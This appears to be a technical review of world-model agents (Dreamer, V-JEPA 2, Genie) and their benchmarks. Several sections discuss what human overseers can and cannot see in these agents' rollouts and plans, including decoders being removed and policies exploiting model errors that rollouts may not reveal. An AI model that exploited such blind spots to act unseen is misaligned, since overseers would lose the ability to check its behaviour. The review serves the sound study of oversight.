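Reinforcement learning agents usually need new settings for each kind of task. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used the same settings of DreamerV3 for more than 150 tasks in eight families, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots.

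One obstacle was that rewards differ enormously in size between tasks. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 100,000 into 11.5. It also divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that the balance between earning reward and trying new actions stays similar across tasks. It never divides by less than 1, because that would magnify meaningless noise when rewards are rare.

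DreamerV3 outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free method, in all eight families, and matched or beat most of the specialised agents. It also outperformed MuZero on the Atari benchmark overall, but not in every game. In Breakout, for example, MuZero scored 799 and DreamerV3 scored 384 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023 preprint).

The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain a series of items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. In each episode, DreamerV3 received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, including the diamond, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. It was the first agent to find diamonds by learning from its own play, without human recordings or a graded series of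 easier tasks.

DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in each of its ten training runs, and none of the other agents in the comparison found any. But by the end of training, it found one in only 0.4% of episodes, which each lasted up to 30 minutes. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that the agent takes around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. Expert players take 20 to 30 minutes to find one.

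The researchers also made the game easier to learn by giving the agent 25 actions to choose from, including ready-made crafting commands, and by making blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, a player may have to hold the mouse button for hundreds of steps to break one. An untrained agent choosing among 25 actions at random would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of holding the button for 400 steps in a row.

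A rollout of 16 steps covers only 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, so the agent can't have learned by imagining a complete search for a diamond. A reward at the end of the rollout still keeps 0.997¹⁶, or 95%, of its weight, so most of the value the agent is trying to maximize comes from later rewards, which the critic has to estimate. An overseer who watched one of these imagined rollouts would therefore see very little of what the agent was working towards.

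Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals on 14 tasks to find out what shapes the latent state. Performance depended mostly on image reconstruction and less on predicting reward and value. Unlike MuZero's training objective, image reconstruction encourages a model to represent the delivery robot's broken vase even if the vase doesn't affect the reward.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

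*TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3 may find diamonds only occasionally because its recurrent model has too little long-term memory. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) gives a broader reason for replacing that model. Earlier Dreamers could learn fast and accurate models of narrow environments, but their design lacked the capacity for more varied and realistic scenes.

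Dreamer 4 uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer can use separate representations of many earlier frames, whereas a recurrent network must compress the past into one fixed-size list of numbers. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 uses up to 192 frames of context, or 9.6 seconds. It has 2 billion adjustable parameters, including 400 million in the part that compresses and reconstructs frames.

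To predict a frame, the model starts with random noise and removes it in several passes. Many such systems need 64 passes or more, which would be too slow for training in imagination. Dreamer 4 learns to take larger steps, so it needs only four passes. It also adds a little noise to earlier frames during a rollout so that small flaws in them do less harm. With these and other changes, it can generate 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is still slower to sample from than earlier Dreamers.

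The model can learn from video that mostly lacks a record of the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on 2,541 hours of human play but supplied the actions for only part of the footage. They scored each version on how well it predicted 16 frames when given the actions, with 0% matching a model trained with no actions and 100% matching one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on one measure of image accuracy and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%.

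In a harder test, the model received action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, along with unlabelled video of the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different. It still reached 76% and 80% in those regions. Actions such as turning or breaking a block have similar effects everywhere, and the model could apply what it had learned about them to regions it had seen only in unlabelled video.

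The agent that searched for diamonds trained on recordings that included all the players' actions, without playing the game itself. Training had three phases. First, the world model learned to predict the recordings. The agent then learned to copy the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, the policy trained on imagined experience, with a penalty for moving too far from the copied behaviour.

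This agent never returned to the real game to correct its model, so over-optimistic predictions were a particular danger. The policy received the task as input, but the part of the network that predicts frames did not. Otherwise, that part might have learned that a diamond usually follows the instruction to mine one, and predicted a diamond whatever the agent did. The researchers also trained the frame predictions on an even sample of the recordings, without the extra examples of success they used to train the policy.

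The agent played 1,000 hour-long games, in which it was given a fixed sequence of tasks that led to a diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI that had learned from about 100 times as much video, mostly got no further than making sticks. Practice in imagination made the policy more successful and faster in the real game than copying alone did, so much of what it learned from the model must have been right.

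The diamond rates of the two Dreamers are not directly comparable, as the table shows.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Input | 64 × 64 images, plus inventory and health | 640 × 360 images |
| Controls | 25 actions with crafting commands | Mouse and keyboard |
| Block breaking | Sped up | Normal |
| Longest episode | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
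| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

### Two successors from 2026

Vision-language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about the world. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DWELL, which turns one such model into both world model and policy. DWELL follows a loop like Dreamer's, but its latent states are trained to match features that a pretrained video network extracts from the frames, rather than to reconstruct the frames themselves.

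With the same small vision-language model and the same amount of practice, DWELL solved 53% of Sokoban levels, compared with 44% for an adapted version of LeWorldModel and 29% for PPO. DWELL averaged 38% over five environments, while GRPO, the best model-free method, averaged 28%. GRPO was much better at navigation, scoring 73% to DWELL's 39%. Some larger models had higher averages without any practice, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 60%.

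To help a DreamerV3 agent deal with targets that drop out of view, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, gave it an explicit record of where the targets are. As the agent moves in imagination, the program updates each target's direction and distance. The agent scored 30.4 in a large maze where it has to return to places it has seen. A version in which the actor and critic used the updated record but the reward predictor did not scored 23.4. An unmodified DreamerV3 scored 2.9, but it also lacked the separately trained networks that located the targets.

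### What an overseer can watch

When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, its actor chooses each action from the current latent state. The agent uses part of the world model to interpret each frame and update its memory, but not to predict what will happen next. It produces only a set of probabilities for the next action, whereas PlaNet planned a sequence of 12 actions at every step, which an overseer could have read.

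Some of its behaviour is also random by design. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, the actor picks uniformly at random from the whole list 1% of the time. Over 100 steps, or five seconds of Minecraft, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once, so even a forecaster with a perfect copy of the policy would get some actions wrong.

An overseer who has the world model can predict the agent's behaviour by running its policy inside the model. Starting from the agent's current state, the overseer could generate 100 rollouts and count how many end with the player falling into lava. If 7 do, the estimated risk is 7%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Unlike a plan, the rollouts show what the policy would probably do in many possible futures, but they may not reveal errors in the model that the policy learned to exploit in training. Generating them also takes time, and a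 developer who wanted a smaller or faster product could leave out the parts of the model needed to do it.

The overseer needs a decoder to watch the rollouts. Wu and colleagues mention human inspection as one of the decoder's benefits, but the policy can learn without a decoder, so designers may remove it, as DWELL's designers did. *MuDreamer* (2024) also describes a version of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstructing images.

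There is reasonable evidence that the decoded frames reflect much of the latent state. The decoder and the actor both work from hₜ and zₜ, and DreamerV3's performance depends heavily on training that state to reproduce images. In *Dream to Control* and the *Nature* paper, Hafner and colleagues also gave their models five frames from unseen videos, then only the actions, and decoded the predictions for the next 45 steps. The published examples from mazes and simulated robots stayed close to the real videos, so the latent state must have carried the layout of the scene through all 45 steps.

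However, these comparisons test whether the frames match reality, not whether they show everything the actor uses. A Dreamer decoder could leave out a small but important object, as the decoder trained with MuZero often did with the ball in Breakout. A 2 × 2 pixel object covers only 0.1% of a 64 × 64 image.

Dreamer 4 ties the pictures more closely to the prediction. It has no separate recurrent memory, so any information its world model carries forward must come from recent actions and the same frame representations that the decoder turns into pictures. People have also tested these pictures by playing Minecraft inside the model. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time, so an overseer might see the agent holding an iron pickaxe in one imagined frame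 and something else a few seconds later, with no event to explain it.

The maze experiments by Li, Tian and colleagues give indirect evidence about what the frames don't show. The researchers measured how strongly imagined rollouts predicted a reward when the agent was about to reach a target. When the reward predictor used only the latent state, the score was 0.48 for visible targets but only 0.15 for remembered targets that were out of view, even though the latent state had received the positions of both. Giving the predictor direct access to the updated record raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.59. The information had either faded from the latent state during the rollout or remained in a form that the reward predictor couldn't use well, and a decoded picture of the maze would not show which.

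A more direct test would be to alter the latent state and see whether the decoded frame and the actor's behaviour change together. If a change makes the actor turn away from lava while the decoded frame stays the same, the actor is using information that an overseer can't see in the frame.

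## V-JEPA 2: planning robot actions without predicting pixels

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. It is the same general kind of video network as the one whose features DWELL's latent states are trained to match. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video without reconstructing any of it. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements.

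V-JEPA 2 uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 as part of a plan for agents that act under built-in constraints. An encoder turns each part of a video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of one part from those of the others. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue that such a model can focus on what is predictable, like the path of a moving object, while a model that has to draw every pixel must also account for details like the exact position of each blade of grass.

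### Predicting what is hidden

During pretraining, the program cuts a video into small blocks, hides some of them and minimises

L = ‖P(E(x), m) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

Here x is the visible part of the video, y is the whole video and m marks the positions of the hidden blocks. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the target numbers for the hidden blocks. As in DreamerV3's losses, sg marks a part that training treats as fixed.

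The encoder could make this error zero by giving every video the same representation, which the predictor could predict perfectly. This is called collapse, and it can't happen when the target is a real frame, because the network can't change the frame. V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. Training can't pull these targets directly towards the predictions, so collapse is much less likely in practice, even though it would still give zero error.

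Other models prevent collapse in different ways. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FF-JEPA* that the choice of method also determines what the representation keeps. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small JEPA whose encoder and predictor are learned together. Its training uses SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions, which identical representations cannot match. Another method is inverse dynamics, in which a network must infer an action from the representations immediately before and after it. DINO-WM uses a frozen pretrained encoder, which can't collapse because it no longer changes.

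A representation can also leave out the robot. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. Within a recording the background stays still and is easy to predict, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the arm. Plans made with this model were no better than leaving the arm where it was. Adding inverse dynamics, which requires the model to infer the arm's movement from its representations, fixed the problem because the background doesn't show how the arm moved.

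### From internet video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 extends V-JEPA, a model introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million samples and the encoder to a billion parameters. In one test, the model predicted what a cook would do one second later. Its top five guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Researchers have also used V-JEPA models to test whether learning from video teaches intuitive physics.

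At this stage, the model can fill in missing video, but its predictions don't depend on a robot's actions. To change that, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings, including failed attempts, without rewards or task labels. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The resulting action-conditioned model, V-JEPA 2-AC, uses recent frames, gripper states and actions to predict the next frame's representation, which consists of about 360,000 numbers (16 × 16 × 1,408). In part of its training, it predicts two steps in a row so that it learns to continue from its own output.

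### One round of the cross-entropy method

A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner encodes the picture and uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted result has a similar representation.

Suppose the only choice is how far to move the gripper to the right, and each representation has just two numbers. The goal picture's representation is (5, 2.5). The planner starts with a bell curve centred on 0 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and draws five moves from it. Negative moves are to the left.

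| Move | Predicted representation | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| −6 cm | (−6, −3) | 11 + 5.5 = 16.5 |
| −2 cm | (−2, −1) | 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 |
| 1 cm | (1, 0.5) | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 4 cm | (4, 2) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 7 cm | (7, 3.5) | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The planner keeps the best two moves, 4 cm and 7 cm. Their mean, 5.5 cm, and standard deviation, 1.5 cm, define the bell curve for the next round. If that round produces 3.9, 4.8, 5.6, 6.4 and 7.3 cm, the best two are 4.8 and 5.6, and the mean becomes 5.2. After the last round, the planner returns the mean. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and starts again.

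Replanning can correct some of the model's errors. In one test, the gripper had to move 10 cm, but the predicted distance to the goal was smallest for a move of about 5 cm. The direction was right, so a robot that planned again from there could still reach the goal.

### The robot trials

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to copy recorded robot actions, and Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. They had fine-tuned both on DROID, and Cosmos used the same planning method as V-JEPA 2-AC. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, out of ten per task in each laboratory.

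| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | 60 | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 | 70 | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick and place a box | 10 | 65 | 50 | 0 |

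Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, testing 80 candidates in each of ten rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and tested 800 per round, so each of its predictions was about 150 times faster. Cosmos could have searched more thoroughly with more time, but one pick-and-place attempt with it already took over an hour.

The researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The model has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view.

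For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also gave the planner three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The planner worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 time steps respectively. A person had therefore already divided the task into stages, and the planner only had to find the movements for each one.

### When moving closer is the wrong move

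*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC failed all 50 attempts to pick and place a cup and all 50 with a box when the planner had only a picture of the final result, without the intermediate pictures.

The final picture shows the cup in its new place with the gripper nearby. If the empty gripper goes straight there, part of the scene soon matches the picture. Fetching the cup first may make the match worse, so a planner that looks only a few actions ahead will tend to reject that move.

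Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that this can stop a planner even when its predictions are perfect and it always finds the action with the best score. In their example, the agent can only move forward along the curve (s, s²), and its goal is at s = 2, the point (2, 4). At s = −1, the point (−1, 1), its squared distance from the goal is 3² + 3² = 18. The farthest it can get in one plan is s = −0.375, where the squared distance is about 20.5. Every shorter move also increases the distance, so the planner chooses to stay still, and it makes the same choice after each new observation.

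Distances between representations can also be misleading because making a world model's predictions accurate doesn't fix how far apart it puts two situations. Suppose the current state is at (0, 0), goal A at (1, 0) and goal B at (0, 2), so A is nearer. If the designers multiply the first number by 10 everywhere and adjust the predictor to match, its predictions are just as accurate. But A is now at (10, 0), and B is nearer. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves a general version of this result. In practice, for example, the encoder may give almost the same representation to two places on opposite sides of a wall, even though the route between them is long.

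### How far ahead the score is useful

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how far these problems limit planning, using predictors trained on five frozen encoders for simulated robot-arm tasks. At many points in successful demonstrations, the test compared the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives. A model counted as reliable if it ranked the expert's actions above at least 90% of the alternatives on average.

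The tasks took 16 to 53 steps, but with five-step rollouts the models were reliable only when the target was five to ten steps away. A predictor 81 times larger predicted more accurately but did not extend this range.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored each result by the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets. Success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. Success with the learned model was 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions could hardly have helped in that setting.

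Longer rollouts helped. When the planner predicted all the way to the target, it could rank actions reliably for targets at least twenty steps away, despite accumulating errors. On the full tasks, a planner that used no new observations after the start succeeded 23% of the time. The success rate rose to 30% with replanning from new observations, 47% with predictions that reached the goal, and 76% with nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration.

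Predicting only a short way ahead can be enough if another system proposes sensible actions. Alrasheed and colleagues took a robot policy that follows written instructions, had it propose eight options at a time, and let the world model choose among them. The policy's success rate rose from 65% to 77%.

### Planning with subgoals

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* obtains nearby subgoals without an expert by adding a second world model that predicts further ahead in each step, by up to a few seconds. This model uses macro-actions, each a list of four numbers that summarises a chunk of ordinary movements. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the final picture, and the first representation it predicts becomes the lower planner's target. Both planners plan again as new pictures arrive.

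With this addition, V-JEPA 2-AC picked and placed a cup in 70% of attempts and a box in 60%, compared with 0% for both without it. Its success rate at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. The lower-level model had the same architecture and the same training data, about 130 hours of robot recordings, with and without the addition, so the hierarchy accounts for the improvement. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

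H-JEPA, from October 2026, goes further by giving each level its own representation as well as its own timescale. It starts with LeWorldModel, which also struggles with distant goals. Liu and colleagues cite success rates on PushT of 94% for goals 25 steps away, 53% for 50 steps and 18% for 75. Zhang and colleagues add levels on top of LeWorldModel, each taking steps twice as long as the level below.

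The largest gain was on Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. LeWorldModel succeeded 18.0% of the time, a two-level model 39.3%, and a three-level model 73.3%. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63.3%. As measured at the lowest level, nearly all distant parts of the maze were about equally far from the goal, so this distance gave the planner little guidance. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

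The gain seems to have come from combining the better distances with planning at three levels. When Zhang and colleagues used the three-level model's highest representation only to score ordinary one-level plans, the success rate was 22.0%. When they kept three levels of planning but made them share one representation, the success rate was a little over half of H-JEPA's.

With three levels, H-JEPA did poorly on PushT, probably because the short recordings left too little data to train the top level. The researchers compared its plans for real robots with recorded human movements but did not let it control an arm.

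Planning at several levels can also take a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA starts from 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and adjusts them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA instead generates several proposals in a single pass and picks the best.

### Better targets without a hierarchy

Liu and colleagues took subgoals from the world model's training data. Their planner looks for a recording that begins like the current picture and ends like the goal picture, then aims for the frame five steps after the beginning. With the LeWorldModels and the search unchanged, average success on four tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. Two rounds of the cross-entropy method with these targets worked better than 30 rounds aimed at the final goal. On PushT, all 89 successful attempts included a detour, while 100 of the 125 failures when aiming for the final goal ended with the agent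 stuck in place. The method depends on finding a similar route in the recordings, which would be harder for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

Masip and colleagues also remove the need for a goal picture. They train a separate network to predict what the scene should look like next, using videos of expert demonstrations, such as a robot arm under human control, with no record of the actions. They then use the world model to find actions that produce that scene.

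A planner can also replace the misleading distance with a learned estimate. RP1, the planner from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, learns how to improve a plan and scores each predicted state with a critic that estimates how many steps remain. In a two-room environment with goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded 13.3% of the time with LeWorldModel's own distances and 73.0% with the critic. RP1 reached 99.3% using 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. With a different world model, the critic did not help the cross-entropy method, but RP1 still succeeded 94.0% of the time, so learning how to improve a plan helped apart from the critic.

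### Which design choices matter

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied one part of these systems at a time. The cross-entropy method was the best planner overall. Methods that adjust a plan step by step in the direction that improves its score did well on simple reaching tasks but got stuck in mazes. The predictor needed at least two frames to infer speed. Readings of the robot's own position also helped, because a small movement near the goal barely changes the picture. Without these readings, the arm often reached the right area and then swung back and forth.

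Larger models helped on real robot data but not in simulation. Training the predictor on its own output worked best with two steps in simulation and six on real data. Accurate rollouts did not guarantee successful plans.

Encoders from the DINO family, which learn from still images, led to better plans than V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so that when an object moves, only a few parts of the representation change. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) introduced V-JEPA 2.1, which applies its training loss to the visible blocks of a video as well as the hidden ones, to capture finer spatial detail. That may be why Alrasheed and colleagues found it the most consistent of the five encoders they compared. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a further gain from representing objects explicitly. Its planner succeeded on 86.1% of the paper's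 robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1. Giving the V-JEPA 2.1 planner a better predictor but no object slots raised its success rate to 58.3%.

The largest model of this kind is RoboJEPA, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) built on V-JEPA 2.1. Its predictor has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 6,700 hours of recorded actions by 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, given one picture of the final state and no subgoals, it grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50% and picked and placed one in 27%. The 4-billion-parameter version had success rates of 60%, 30% and 21%. Scale therefore made some long tasks possible without a hierarchy, but most pick-and-place attempts still failed.

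Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of their two largest models to within about 1%. The models' abilities changed less smoothly. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² calculations, after which models of several sizes began to succeed. A developer could use such a curve to forecast the next model's average error, but would need separate tests to find out what a robot could do with the model.

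### What an overseer can see

Before V-JEPA 2-AC moves the robot, an overseer can inspect the goal picture, the proposed action and the action's score. The action is easy to read because it is in physical units, such as 5 cm to the left with the gripper closing. But in the timed trials, the planner looked only one action ahead (a quarter of a second in the training videos), so the overseer would know the robot's next movement and its final goal, but not the route between them.

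The score reduces about 360,000 differences to one number, so a higher score could mean that the cup is slightly out of place or that it has tipped over. The score also covers only the end of the rollout. If the delivery robot from the MuZero example planned this way, breaking a vase would worsen its score only if the vase appeared in the goal picture and the encoder represented it. Knocking over a vase outside the camera's view would not worsen the score.

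A hierarchical planner gives people more to inspect, because its upper level produces subgoals a few seconds ahead. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a decoder that turns these subgoals into pictures, although neither training nor planning uses it. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need a decoder, because each subgoal is already a frame from a real recording. However, that frame shows the planner's target rather than the model's prediction of what will happen.

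Decoded pictures can give a misleading impression of what the world model predicted. RoboJEPA's decoder is a video generator that produces four frames for every one the world model predicts, so it has to make up the movement in between. Much of a video's smoothness and sharpness may therefore come from the decoder.

H-JEPA's higher levels also leave things out, because training encourages each level to keep only what it can predict over its own timescale. In one environment, a dot that the agent doesn't control drifts around four rooms and sometimes jumps to a random place. In pictures decoded from the higher levels, the agent remains visible but the dot fades. A person walking through a robot's workspace could also be hard to predict several seconds ahead, and so might be missing from the long-range plan. The lowest level still represents the dot, so an overseer would need to check the short-range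 predictions as well.

Overseers can also test the world model before they rely on it. Terver and colleagues gave several models a scene with a robot's gripper around a cup and two fixed sequences of actions. In one, the gripper closed and moved up, and in the other, it opened and moved up. The cup should rise only in the first. The decoded predictions from their own model showed this difference more accurately than those from V-JEPA 2-AC or DINO-WM.

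## Genie and Veo: video generators as places to train and test agents

V-JEPA 2-AC could learn the effects of a robot's movements only because someone had recorded those movements. Most internet video has no such record. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Genie on videos of computer games without data on which buttons the players had pressed, and people could still control the worlds it generated. By 2025, the company could generate video realistic enough for a robot's policy to act on it as if it came from the robot's own cameras. An overseer can use such a generator to watch a policy in situations that would be too dangerous to set up.

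### Inferring the actions

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a model on videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a scrolling scene. After filtering, they had 30,000 hours of play from hundreds of games, cut into 16-second clips at ten frames a second. The model has about 11 billion parameters, nearly all in the last of its three parts.

A tokenizer compresses the video into tokens, each one of 1,024 possible codes. A latent action model infers what action might have been taken between one frame and the next. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and represents the change with one of only eight codes, which Bruce and colleagues call latent actions. Its decoder predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Since the decoder never receives the next frame, training pushes the encoder to put into the code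 whatever the earlier frames don't reveal.

The dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and the latent action. It starts with all the new tokens hidden and fills them in over 25 passes. The tokenizer then turns them into a picture.

After training, Genie uses only the latent action model's list of eight codes. A person supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a child's sketch, and at each step picks one of these codes, numbered 0 to 7. The person learns by trial what each number does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller, because a number that moves the character left in one picture also does so in others.

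### A sprite that moves left or right

A small example shows why the codes come to stand for actions. Suppose the screen is a row of five cells with a sprite in the third, so the frame is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). In half the recordings the sprite then moves left, giving (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and in the other half it moves right, giving (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

Without a code, the decoder does best by predicting the average, (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Its squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whichever way the sprite goes. If the encoder sends one code for left and another for right, the error falls to zero. The same two codes also work when the sprite starts in the second or fourth cell, because the decoder can get the starting position from the previous frame.

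With five codes, the encoder could instead use each code to mark the cell where the sprite ends up. That would also reduce the error to zero, but a code would then mean "appear in cell 4" rather than "move right", and a player could ask for jumps that never happened in the recordings. A short list of codes makes this less likely. Bruce and colleagues also wanted the list to be short enough for people to play with.

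The method finds changes that the past doesn't predict, whether or not the player caused them. Suppose the sky above the sprite is a second row of five cells, where a cloud three cells wide also drifts left or right at random. Failing to predict the cloud's direction adds 1.0 to the error, since four cells are uncertain, while failing to predict the sprite's adds 0.5. With only two codes, the model would learn to use them for the cloud's direction, and a player who pressed a button would move the cloud. In platform games, the whole view usually scrolls when the character runs, so the player's actions probably cause most of the large unpredictable changes.

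To measure how much control the codes give, Bruce and colleagues compared predictions made with the inferred actions to those made with random ones. After four frames, the squared error was roughly a third lower with the inferred actions, a gain of 1.91 decibels. When the latent action model worked from tokens instead of the original pixels, the gain was only 1.33 decibels, perhaps because compression had removed some information about movement.

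### From latent actions to a policy

Latent actions can also help an agent learn from video. Bruce and colleagues took recordings of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that almost certainly wasn't in Genie's training data, and used the latent action model to label each step with one of its eight codes. They then trained a policy to predict these codes from the current frame. To let the policy play, they translated the codes into CoinRun's controls using a small set of recordings that included the expert's real actions.

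With as few as 200 of these labelled examples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions. The translation did not depend on what was on the screen, so each code must have meant roughly the same thing in different situations.

A separate 2.5-billion-parameter model learned from videos of robot arms, again without their recorded actions. Some of its codes consistently produced movement down, up or to the left, and it could show a bag of crisps deforming in the gripper. But a code for "left" doesn't specify how many centimetres the arm moves, which a tester would need to know before running a real robot's policy in such a model.

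### What changed up to Genie 4

The first Genie generated about one frame a second and could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video. If a door was out of view for longer than that, the model had no record of it. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to 3D worlds and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) was the first version to respond in real time without a separate, lower-quality model.

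| Version | Announced | Controls | Speed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | Eight latent actions | About 1 frame a second | 16 frames of memory |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Keyboard and mouse | Real time only at reduced quality | Mostly 10–20 seconds, at most a minute |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Navigation, and text to change the scene | 24 frames a second | A few minutes, with about a minute of visual memory |
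| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Navigation and text | Real time | Up to two minutes |

The last two rows seem to measure different things. In *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, Gangwar (2026) describes Genie 4's two minutes as double Genie 3's limit. That puts Genie 3's limit at one minute, which fits the length of its visual memory better than the few minutes its developers gave for overall consistency.

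Genie 4 also generates sound, including speech. It relies on two other Google models. Gemini Omni helps make the scene look and behave like the real world. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request for a complicated event into steps, checks the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and changes the steps if the user intervenes.

A guide is useful for telling a story but could spoil a test of an agent. If the prompt describes a robot carrying a tray to a table, the guide may steer the scene towards that outcome even when the robot's policy would have dropped the tray. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3 receives the agent's actions but not its goal. Dreamer 4's designers kept the task from its frame predictor for a similar reason. Anyone testing an agent in Genie 4 would need to keep the agent's task out of the prompt or turn the guide off.

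According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift during long sessions, navigation or complex edits. It also lists complex interactions and spatial accuracy as unsolved. Viewers of the launch videos noticed a castle tower that changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet although the prompt had specified none. These are scattered observations from videos the company had shortened, so they don't show how often such errors occur in a full session. The launch didn't include a physics benchmark.

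Outside developers can now look for these errors themselves. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers through the Gemini API a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

### Agents inside generated worlds

Google DeepMind has run SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, in worlds generated by successive Genie models. In one Genie 2 world, generated from a picture of a forest with two cabins, Parker-Holder and colleagues told SIMA to open the blue door or the red one. They also tested the generator by having SIMA walk behind a house to see whether the world stayed consistent. In Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter had a newer version of SIMA pursue goals that required longer sequences of actions.

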